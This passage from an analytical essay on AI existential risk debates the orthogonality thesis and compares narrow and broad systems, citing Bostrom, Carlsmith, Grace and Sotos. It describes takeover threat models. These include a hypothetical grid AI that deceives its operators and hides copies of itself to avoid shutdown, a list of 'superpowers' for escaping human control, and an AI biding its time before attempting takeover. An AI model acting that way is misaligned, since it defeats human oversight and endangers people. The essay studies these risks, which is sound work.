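Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the standard statement of the opposing view. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligent AI could therefore want nothing except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

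The simplest argument for the thesis comes from Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone may know that a coat would keep a stranger warm, but they have no reason to hand it over unless they want the stranger to be warm or want something else that giving the coat would achieve. If Hume was right, an AI that learns more about people gets better at satisfying whatever desires it already has, but what it learns can't by itself make it care about people.

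Bostrom argues that the thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring them, or it might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, an AI might lack some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts and still be very powerful.

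This last reply is weaker for an AI that is superhuman in every domain. An AI that lacks the faculty for moral understanding is superhuman in only some domains, however many those are. So if moral facts do motivate whoever fully grasps them, Bostrom's example shows that a partly superintelligent system could be dangerous but leaves open whether a fully superintelligent one could be. *The domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, makes the related criticism that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom's thesis allows.

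If an AI had no missing faculties, Bostrom would have to rely mainly on the idea that its desires could be strong enough to override what it knows about morality. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a blog commentary on his book, notes that his replies depend heavily on this idea. Bostrom supposes that engineers could give an AI overwhelming final goals that stay the same over time. That seems possible in principle, since some people have one desire that overrides everything else they know. Häggström's example is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother.

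Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a restricted version, that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use. One of his arguments is that if all superintelligent systems converged on a small set of goals, no designer could build one with any other goal, even a designer who knew about the convergence and did everything possible to prevent it. He thinks this convergence sounds plausible only because people picture a superintelligence as a wise being. If it is described as a very efficient algorithm, it sounds much less likely to take up morality. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

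His best argument separates the understanding from the goal by pairing two hypothetical AIs. One is an "oracle" that accurately answers questions about what a given action would lead to. The other has ordinary human ability and some arbitrary goal. The second AI asks the oracle about each of its options and picks the one that best serves its goal, so the pair acts with superhuman foresight for a goal that the oracle need not share. Someone who thinks understanding guarantees goodness has to say that such an oracle is impossible or that it would refuse to answer. But if the oracle refuses, the protection comes from its willingness to refuse, and the question is still whether understanding produces that willingness.

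### Whether reflection would change a foolish goal

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, for only one kind of intelligence. The thesis is one of two premises in the argument for existential risk from AI, as they reconstruct it. The other is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. An AI would need general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, to escape control, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find efficient ways to reach a given goal without questioning it.

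They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out his orders, and general intelligence to a commander, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child can likewise decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. A chess program can't do this because it has no information about anything outside the game.

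That limitation also makes the program harmless. To threaten humanity, it would have to think about more than the board. According to Müller and Cannon, writers on AI risk would expect a vastly improved Go program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they wouldn't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, and argue that a program able to realise so much that is relevant to its goal should also be able to realise that it can question the goal.

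They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they admit they could be wrong and think the stakes justify further work. They still expect danger from highly capable AI with merely instrumental intelligence, which could cause significant and perhaps catastrophic damage if it is badly designed or misused. They fear such a savant more than a fully superintelligent system.

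Häggström replies that the Go program could consider every thought on the list, but a problem arises when it has to decide whether the ethical ones are true. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. While it is deciding, it still judges "better" by the number of paperclips, so its reflection will nearly always confirm the goal it started with. Bostrom lists the protection of final goals among the things that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek, because an agent is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants it later.

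There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goals give it a reason to change them. Häggström describes a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maker and offers it a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts ecosystem protection as a goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor finds. The paperclip maker agrees because agreeing yields more paperclips. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it, or because it already has a final goal of becoming, say, more compassionate.

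Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which a defender of motivating moral facts would deny. Even so, Müller and Cannon's argument from reflection isn't independent of the argument from moral facts, since it needs most of the same assumptions. Reflection can reliably improve an AI's goals only if the AI has a standard that doesn't come from those goals, and moral realism is the obvious place to look for one.

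The argument that greater understanding brings better values is stronger for an AI whose goals are vague or in conflict. Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals when those goals clash, and Bostrom suggests that humans let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. An AI that learned its goals from many varied examples might be more like a person in this respect than like the paperclip maker. Reflection could then change its goals considerably, because some of its motives would give it reasons to criticise others.

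Greater understanding might not improve an AI's values, because the reasoning that leads it to abandon a foolish goal can also lead it to abandon a decent one. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog warned that superintelligences designed to be friendly might one day realise that people don't matter, and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose. In that case, reflection would increase the risk from an AI that began with good goals.

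Häggström, crediting a suggestion by Armstrong, suggests that an AI's goals might change as it reflects and then settle at one of several resting points. There would be more of these than the single one that motivating moral facts would produce, but far fewer than the orthogonality thesis allows. Engineers would have to learn which resting points are good for people and start the AI close enough to one of those. Reflection would then improve an AI's values only if they were roughly decent to begin with.

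### What is possible and what training makes likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds could exist, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence is likely to have bad goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim about possibility but then shift to a stronger one about likelihood, and so overstate the chance of a hostile AI. It finds the same ambiguity in Armstrong's paper.

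The complaint is partly fair, but both philosophers drew the distinction. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose. Armstrong points out that a specific team will build the first advanced AIs, using specific methods and probably aiming at a narrow range of goals, so for designers his conclusion is mainly a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis just as cautiously, saying that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Understood this way, the thesis refutes the claim that the chance of bad goals must fall to zero as AI becomes more capable, but it leaves open how large that chance is and whether it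 rises or falls.

Some recent critics deny that intelligence and values are separate in practice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair objection to the view that a mind is a planner that can be given any goal. But those values served the organism, and they can make it dangerous to people, as a tiger's do. If the argument carries over to AI, it suggests that an AI's values will reflect whatever its training selected for, which could be helpfulness or high scores.

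Others appeal to how current models respond. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a study of robot ethics based on science fiction, claims that its data challenge the orthogonality thesis, though data about existing models can't refute a claim about possible ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper sceptical of the case for AI risk, tests a familiar scenario by asking a language model to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons. The paper concludes that nobody should assume a superintelligent agent would have a primitive understanding of morality. That seems right, but the test measures what the model says about an imaginary choice, and an AI that understood morality without caring about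 it could give the same answer.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) disagrees. It rejects the idea that wisdom is just intelligence with more computing power and better data: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." It expects the problem of intelligence without wisdom to be worst at superintelligence, where a corrupt goal does the most damage. But part of its case is that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, which won't persuade an opponent who already doubts the thesis. The paper also concedes that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom isn't sharp and that wisdom is harder to measure. Its practical proposal, a separate layer that governs what the AI optimises, doesn't depend on resolving the philosophical dispute.

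Broad ability and decent values could still go together in practice, even with no logical connection between them. A model trained on a wide range of human writing learns how people praise, blame and comfort one another as well as facts about chemistry, law and medicine, while a chess program learns none of this. Developers can then make the broad model far more capable by rewarding it for correct answers or finished tasks, as they did with the models that learned to cheat on coding tests, but this may add a great deal of skill without adding any concern for people. Whether a more capable system also has better values may therefore depend on which kind of training made it more capable.

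## How breadth adds to the power of an AI with bad goals

If greater understanding doesn't guarantee good values, some very capable AI systems may have bad ones. People who think full superintelligence is the greater danger imagine such a system, keep its bad goal fixed, and ask what each added ability would let it do that it couldn't do before.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines an AI that runs the electrical grid for two towns. A flaw in its objectives makes it send power only to town A during certain storms. Town B loses electricity, and people there may die, but the AI does not try to gain or keep influence. Its operators can stop the harm by taking it off the grid.

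Now suppose, going beyond Carlsmith's example, that the AI gains abilities while its goal stays the same. With good general knowledge of the world, it can work out that its operators will remove it after the next bad storm and that town A will then have to share. It can do little about this while it can only open and close switches. If it learns to break into computers, it can hide a copy of itself where the operators won't look. If it learns to write persuasively, it can convince them that a damaged line caused the blackout. If it also becomes good at business, it can rent its own servers and hire people who have never heard of either town.

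At the end of the story, the AI's only goal is still to keep the lights on in town A. But its operators could have switched off the original system, and they might not realise that they need to stop the later one. Persuading them that they don't need to takes a good understanding of people, which critics such as Pinker count on to prevent disasters.

### Instrumental convergence

The grid AI acquires copies, money and helpers, though none of them is part of its goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, because some means help with almost any goal. Carlsmith lists five, taken from Bostrom: staying in existence, protecting one's current goals from change, thinking better, developing technology, and acquiring resources. Bostrom followed earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

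An experiment at OpenAI, which Carlsmith describes, produced a rudimentary version of this behaviour. Researchers trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place to keep the seekers out of their room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to grab the ramp first and lock it inside. Controlling objects helped both teams win, though nobody had rewarded them for it. This is only weak evidence about advanced AI. Carlsmith isn't sure how much planning the players did, and the researchers weren't trying to discourage them from taking control of things, whereas a company selling an AI assistant would.

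A common objection is that people are intelligent and make plans, yet few try to rule the world. Carlsmith answers that most people are held back because they have roughly the same abilities as their neighbours, face laws and social pressure, and care about not hurting others. It makes little sense for most people to devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

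Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same observation. She would like some good romance, and she grants that ruling the universe would help, but trying to do so would take an absurd amount of effort. She thinks this is true of almost any human goal, and asks how much easier takeover would have to be for an AI before it became the obvious choice. Carlsmith and Grace both think the case for seeking power depends on how hard it is to get, and breadth makes it easier. An AI that can already hack, trade and persuade may need very little effort to gain a little more influence.

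Ability affects whether an AI tries to take over, as well as whether it succeeds. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a later essay by Carlsmith, assumes that an AI will rationally attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success, and that it judges its chances fairly well. An AI with bad goals and a one-in-a-thousand chance of success might do honest work for years, because its owners would shut it down after a failed attempt. If it then gained the abilities it lacked, it might attempt a takeover without any change in its goals. A savant with poor judgement might try too early, which would harm people nearby but would be easier for everyone else to survive.

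Carlsmith regards instrumental convergence as a prediction about what AI systems will usually do. As an exception, training might produce an AI that never considers seizing power, much as most people never consider murder. He would welcome this, but he suspects it would be a "delicate dance". The AI would understand the world well enough to see that seizing power would serve its goal, and it would have to keep overlooking that fact whenever it made a plan.

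### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith chose three conditions to identify the systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously. The AlphaGo and business-plan examples in the table are his.

| Condition | What a system needs | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion | A chess program, whose skill brings little power |
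| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world | A model that writes an excellent business plan on request, but not to advance any objective of its own |
| Strategic awareness | Its model of the world shows fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people | AlphaGo, which plans but has a model only of the Go board |

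Carlsmith says explicitly that none of the three conditions requires full superintelligence, or even AGI. He treats them as necessary for serious danger but not sufficient. A savant can meet all three. For example, an assistant that is superhuman only at breaking into computers would meet them if it made plans in which its own shutdown was an obstacle.

An AI that is superhuman in only some domains can't seek power if its knowledge is too narrow. Seeking power takes strategic awareness, which requires broad knowledge of how the world works, including what people would do if a machine resisted them. Carlsmith sets the bar at roughly human level: a system should be able to answer questions such as "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as people can. This requires moderate breadth, much of which current language models get from the text they learn from. Going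 from average to superhuman understanding makes a system better at seeking power, but it could start without that improvement.

Carlsmith thinks a system skilled at one kind of science, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than one with all those skills, and about as useful for curing cancer. But he warns that the narrower system could still design a new virus, and that a system skilled at hacking could copy itself widely. Whether developers should rely on specialisation for safety depends on policy and competition as well as on the system's power.

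The conditions form part of a six-premise argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5 percent by 2070 when he published the argument in April 2021, and at more than 10 percent a year later. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* lists objections to the argument, including doubts that anyone can build such powerful systems by 2070. Systems have become far more capable since 2021, so this objection is now weaker, but the later premises about whether AI would seek power and succeed remain open to dispute.

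### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

Carlsmith gives examples of tasks that bring power, but not a complete list. Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that might be particularly important to an AI seeking control of the world, and *Superintelligence 8* summarises how each would help it.

| Superpower | What it would be for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
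| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, influencing what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Most of the fields in which AI could surpass people are not on Bostrom's list of six skills. Superhuman ability in translation, radiology or pure mathematics might help an AI indirectly, but it wouldn't do much for a takeover. The number of superhuman skills is therefore a poor guide to danger. An AI with only two, both on Bostrom's list, could be more dangerous than one with a dozen that aren't on it.

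The superpowers also depend on the abilities of other agents. An AI that can break into any bank today will lose its hacking superpower if banks improve their defences enough. Carlsmith makes the same point about hacking and expects future defenders to have their own AI tools.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, notes that the six superpowers closely parallel the means that instrumental convergence predicts agents will seek. Intelligence amplification is a superpower, for example, and almost any agent has reason to want to think better. The parallel suggests why an AI with bad goals and only some of the superpowers might not stay that way. It would have a reason to acquire the ones it lacked, and could use the ones it had to help it do so.

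### A plan that needs five abilities

An invented example shows why breadth can matter more than how far an AI exceeds humans in any one domain. Suppose a takeover plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability: hacking, making money, persuading people, inventing technology, and outwitting whoever tries to stop the plan. If any step fails, the plan fails. Each step's chance of success is independent of the others, so the plan's chance of success is the product of all five.

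| System | Chance at each step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.9 at all five | 59% |
| Lopsided | 0.99 at four, 0.05 at persuasion | 5% |
| Lopsided, with a 50% chance of obtaining persuasion from elsewhere | 0.99 at four, about 0.53 at persuasion | 50% |

The lopsided system is better than the broad one at four of the five steps, but its weakness at the fifth makes it only about a twelfth as likely to succeed. Even if it were perfect at the other four, its chance of success would be only 5 percent.

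But this protection nearly disappears if the system has an even chance of getting the missing ability by hiring people or building another AI. It would then succeed about half the time, compared with 59 percent for the broad system.

Several gaps in an AI's abilities protect people better than one if the AI has to fill each gap separately. With two weak abilities and an even chance of finding help for each, the lopsided system succeeds 27 percent of the time, and with three it succeeds 14 percent of the time. If a single remedy could fill every gap, and the AI had an even chance of obtaining it, the plan would succeed almost half the time however many gaps there were. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether any one ability can substitute for all the rest.

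The example simplifies reality in ways that affect the result. The steps of a real plan aren't independent, since a clumsy attempt at persuasion could alert the people who guard the computers. A real AI could also look for a different plan. A broad system would have more plans to choose from, but if the lopsided system found even one that used only its four strong abilities, it would succeed 96 percent of the time.

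### How a system could fill its gaps

The most obvious way for an AI to get skills it lacks is through people. Carlsmith says an AI could get human labour through payment, promises, persuasion or coercion, and notes that some people will do illegal work for money. An AI that is good at investing but very bad at conversation could hire someone charming to speak for it. Sotos's savant also relies on a human operator to make up for what it lacks, but here the AI would choose the operator itself.

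An AI that hires help to cover its weaknesses will usually get help at human level, which is enough to run a front company but perhaps not to outwit a national intelligence service. Each helper might also go to the police. Carlsmith considers secrecy important because a takeover becomes harder once people notice it, and he expects governments, banks and computing centres to be watching for suspicious activity. A system with poor social skills would also be bad at judging which helpers to trust, so it would find it harder to make up for that weakness by hiring.

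Other AI systems could supply skills too. Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated group of specialised systems can behave much like one general agent, and that copies of a single system may share information and coordinate much better than human groups do. The group's combined capabilities may therefore matter more for safety than those of any one member. For example, a company might have ten narrow systems that each lack some important skills but have all of those skills as a group.

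Skill at AI research could fill the most gaps at once, and it is the only remedy in the five-step example that could supply everything missing. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) includes a "self-improvement specialist" among the systems that might start a runaway process of improvement. This AI would be worse than people at most things but especially good at programming and AI research. If it could build a successor with good social skills, strategy and engineering, its own lack of them wouldn't matter for long.

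An AI may not need to be good at AI research if another superpower lets it get someone else to do the research. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, a commenter agreed that intelligence amplification looked the most important of the six superpowers, but pointed out that an AI with superhuman social skills could get human AI researchers to help it. A wealthy AI could presumably hire them.

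Like its own makers, an AI that builds a more capable successor may not know how to give the successor the goal it wants, and the new system might abandon that goal. A cautious AI might wait until it had solved this problem, which might give people more time. But people wouldn't be safe if the AI went ahead anyway, because a successor that abandoned its maker's goal could still have one that was bad for humanity.

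Carlsmith also doubts that every AI with an incentive to improve itself could do so. Self-improvement might require huge amounts of computing power, new data, and time-consuming physical experiments. Training the original system may already have taken enormous resources, and improving it could take more.

### Physical resources, time and opposition

Benthall gives a theoretical reason to doubt that an AI could rapidly improve itself by thinking. He uses a model from Bostrom in which an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent system contributes more effort and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, because the AI finds the easy improvements first, intelligence grows at a steady rate.

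He then considers prediction, which almost any intelligent activity requires, including hacking and social manipulation. In his model, an AI starts with prior beliefs, observes data, and updates its beliefs by a standard rule of probability. There are four things it could try to improve:

- Its calculations could become more accurate, but they can't be better than perfect.
- Its calculations could become faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
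- Its prior beliefs could be closer to the truth, but it has no way to correct them intelligently without data.
- Its data could be better, but it has to get data from the world.

Benthall concludes that a system isolated with only its own code would soon run out of useful improvements, and that policymakers should worry more about who can get and store data. He concedes that this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion. The limits he describes mean that self-improvement has to stop somewhere, but not necessarily near the human level. An AI also doesn't need explosive growth to fill a gap in its abilities. Modest, steady improvement might be enough to take it from poor to adequate at persuasion.

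Benthall's argument also makes breadth look more important. If an AI needs outside hardware and data to improve itself, a system that is superb only at AI research may be stuck, while a broader one could buy computers, hack into them, or persuade someone to run an experiment. The specialist is therefore less alarming than it first appears, unless its owners supply what it needs, and AI companies have good reason to do that for a system that helps with their research.

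Grace's main objection is that human power comes mostly from society and very little from individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person in the 21st century can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people who ever lived. Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat more intelligent than any person to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Carlsmith agrees that outperforming the best individuals is much easier than outperforming the best organisations with the best technology.

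This objection is strong against a single AI moderately above human level in everything, but it weakens as AI becomes more capable or more numerous. Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence requires a system to outdo tens of thousands of experts working together. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating. In her view, much depends on how much mental work they can do in total. If all the world's AI systems amount to slightly more than one von Neumann, they probably can't take over, but if they amount to a million human civilisations, they probably can.

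Grace also questions how much extra ability would help. Some tasks have little "headroom", or room for improvement above the human level. Nobody can win more often at tic-tac-toe than the best human players, and chaos may prevent even a superb forecaster from predicting the weather much further ahead. In contests between opponents, each side's improvements can cancel the other's, as when better advertising makes people more resistant to advertisements. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but considers the question open. If persuasion or strategy has little headroom, making an AI superhuman at it would add less danger than Bostrom's list suggests.

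The most intelligent people don't dominate human society either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Power also depends on money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and an AI might have none of these. If companies own their AI systems and keep the wages, the systems won't build up wealth. But these comparisons are among people, who all have much the same basic abilities, and a gifted person can't be copied ten thousand times as an AI could be. Grace also imagines AI systems that have no property or votes but are so persuasive that people are always at risk of handing them power.

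Physical requirements may be the firmest limit. Carlsmith notes that factories for computer chips cost billions of dollars and that developing new technology can take laboratories, workers and many experiments, all of which are hard to hide. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments for a sudden takeover usually present it as the default outcome of superintelligence without saying how it would physically happen. To map a route from superintelligence to human extinction, Chin had to borrow one from a work of fiction, in which an AI creates bioweapons and builds drones.

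The lack of a detailed route to takeover should lower anyone's confidence that it is easy, but doesn't show that it is impossible, because a weaker player often can't say how a stronger one will win. Carlsmith warns that people can't foresee every option such an AI would have, but also that they shouldn't assume it could do anything the laws of physics allow.

Some of these limits wouldn't change how broad and narrow systems compare. If a shortage of robots halved every system's chance of taking over, a broad system would still be just as many times more dangerous than a narrow one. But an AI can overcome other obstacles with skill. It can earn money it lacks and reduce human suspicion by being likeable, so these obstacles would hinder a broad system less than a narrow one. The sceptics give good reasons to think takeover would be difficult, but much of that difficulty is a reason to worry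 more about broad systems than narrow ones.

### The break-even condition

Barrett and Baum represent a catastrophe as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In their tree, a catastrophe requires both that a superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world and that it acts unsafely. Breadth could affect both conditions. The AI acts unsafely only if, among other things, it doesn't make its own goals safe, and greater moral understanding might lead it to do that. Domination requires, among other things, that containment fails, and a broader system would have more ways to escape.

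The risk is the chance of bad goals multiplied by the chance of success. Breadth breaks even, leaving the risk unchanged, if it lowers the first chance by the same factor as it raises the second. Barrett and Baum didn't put probabilities in their model because many of the quantities were too uncertain, so the figures below are invented.

| System | Chance of bad goals | Chance of success if goals are bad | Risk |
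|---|---|---|---|
| Partly superintelligent, can't fill its gaps | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0% |
| Fully superintelligent | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.2% |
| Partly superintelligent, can often fill its gaps | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10% |

In the first two rows, breadth makes bad goals ten times rarer but success twelve times more likely, so the risk rises slightly. The two systems would be equally risky if the fully superintelligent one had a 50 percent chance of success, or if its chance of having bad goals were about 1 in 60 instead of 1 in 50. These estimates are too rough to tell which system is safer.

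The last row reverses the comparison. If a partly superintelligent system can often obtain the abilities it lacks, it is nearly as powerful as the fully superintelligent one and ten times as likely to have bad goals. People who fear breadth often argue that a partly superintelligent system could easily acquire its missing skills. This creates a difficulty for them, because the easier those skills are to acquire, the less power breadth adds and the more it matters whether breadth improves an AI's goals.

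Breadth is most likely to reduce risk when narrower systems are already dangerous, because a chance of success can't exceed 100 percent. If a savant with bad goals would succeed half the time, breadth can at most double its chance, so breadth lowers the overall risk if it more than halves the chance of bad goals. If the savant would succeed once in a thousand attempts, breadth could make success hundreds of times more likely, and the chance of bad goals would have to fall by a similar factor to compensate. The arguments that understanding brings better values don't support a fall that large, unless moral facts exist and would motivate any mind that fully grasped them.

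## What people could do with an AI that is superhuman in one dangerous field

An AI that is superhuman in only one field and has bad goals must work around its weaknesses in other fields before it can threaten anyone by itself. A human user may be able to supply the missing abilities. The user can also supply the bad intent, so the AI needs no goals of its own. If the two together can already cause a catastrophe, partial superintelligence is the more immediate danger, whatever a fully superintelligent system would do later.

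*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that an expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model with powerful biological skills. It also argues that if progress stays uneven, the first disasters to affect whole societies are likely to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". The article concedes that people would lose control only of a general AI, a stronger claim than Carlsmith would accept.

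Hendrycks and colleagues worry that "AI hackers and virologists" would help terrorists. They also worry that governments could use AI to make the ocean "transparent" and find one another's nuclear submarines. Even a savant that only tracked submarines could weaken the threat of retaliation that discourages nuclear war.

### Central and peripheral systems

Sotos gives the most developed argument that savants matter more than superintelligence. He divides any threat into a central system that makes the decisions, such as a brain or computer, and the peripheral systems it uses to act on the world, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and even words. A superintelligence with no connection to the outside world, like a patient with locked-in syndrome, couldn't hurt anyone, however malevolent it was.

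Peripheral systems can kill without any intelligence directing them, as smallpox did among the Aztecs. They can also make an ordinary mind extremely dangerous. Stalin, who wasn't superintelligent, killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos points out that Stalin couldn't have done this in Switzerland with the same brain.

Sotos concludes that, for any given peripheral system, people with savants will pose the same threats as a superintelligence, and will pose them sooner. He thinks it is misguided to worry today about Bostrom's scenario, in which a superintelligence designs a plague and tricks people into making it, because malevolent people could design one with narrow software and use their own money and staff for the rest. He describes weapon design as a search through an enormous number of possibilities, nearly all of them useless. A savant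 helps by ruling most of them out, which takes no wisdom or social skill. He also doesn't expect the people using savants to provide restraint, since brilliant people can be moral failures.

The words "for any given peripheral system" leave out the work of getting control of that system. Stalin had to win control of the Soviet state before he could use it. Someone who wants a closely guarded weapon has to recruit helpers, deceive guards and keep a secret. A broad AI would help with all of that. A person with a savant can match a superintelligence only where the peripheral system is easy to get. This is partly why Sotos worries most about biotechnology, which has wide public support and doesn't need heavy industry.

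### How the number of dangerous people affects the result

Suppose that N people could each end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same chance P of doing it in any given year. Civilisation gets through one year with probability (1 − P)<sup>N</sup>, and through y years with probability (1 − P)<sup>Ny</sup>. Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time in years:

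median survival time = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

Sotos considers a case in which 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. Civilisation's median survival time is then 231 years, and one more such person shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people the median is 23 years, and one more shortens it by less than seven hours, because the reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of people. If the first superintelligence is just one more such actor, it hardly changes the median.

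Sotos allows for the possibility that a murderous superintelligence might be far more dangerous than one biologist. An actor k times as dangerous as the others counts as k actors, as long as nobody's yearly chance of ending civilisation is above about 0.1. In 2008, researchers on existential risk gave a 5 percent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Sotos generously assumes a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation every year, which makes the AI equivalent to about 50,000 of his biologists. He argues that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely than software that would try to kill everyone, and would arrive sooner.

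But adding the equivalent of 50,000 people to his original 3,000 cuts the median from 231 years to about 13. The table shows the median for other values of N, with P at one in a million throughout.

| People able to end civilisation | Median survival | Loss from one more person | Median survival with a superintelligence at 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,931 years | 69 years | 13.5 years |
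| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

The superintelligence makes little difference only in the bottom row, where people would probably end civilisation within four years even without it. So superintelligence is unimportant only if N is already large. At these odds, the AI and the people are equally dangerous when N is about 50,000.

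Sotos got the figure of 180,000 by counting the people who had written at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He uses it as a rough estimate of how many people have enough knowledge. He also considers the possibility that an attacker would need a billion dollars as well. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had that much, which would make the median 251 years. A superintelligence at 0.05 a year would again cut that to about 13.

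The figure of 180,000 people may be too high if each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing civilisation to collapse. If that had been true every year since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14 percent chance of lasting until 2026. This evidence is limited, because civilisation may have been lucky, and if it had collapsed, there might be nobody left to make the calculation.

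Sotos also describes a ceiling effect. If people already have a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even the most dangerous AI can add only 1 percentage point. He accepts the odd consequence that better savants would reduce the threat from superintelligence, because they would leave less risk for it to add. This would not improve safety overall. His calculation suits his question of where to spend limited resources now. If the aim is instead to compare how dangerous the actors are, his higher figure makes one superintelligence as dangerous as 50,000 people armed with biotechnology.

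### Whether the actors are independent

The formula is sensitive to the assumption that people's chances are independent. Suppose nobody knows whether a civilisation-ending microbe is possible, and the odds are even. If it is possible, each of the 3,000 people has a yearly chance of two in a million of making one, and if it isn't, they have no chance. Each person's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but civilisation now has an even chance of never being destroyed by this weapon, so its chance of surviving any given number of years stays above one half. There is no longer a median survival time, which was 231 years under the formula, though the number of people and their average danger haven't changed.

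Real attackers' chances of success would also rise and fall together. A good vaccine would hinder all of them, and if a dangerous AI model leaked, it might help thousands of people on the same day.

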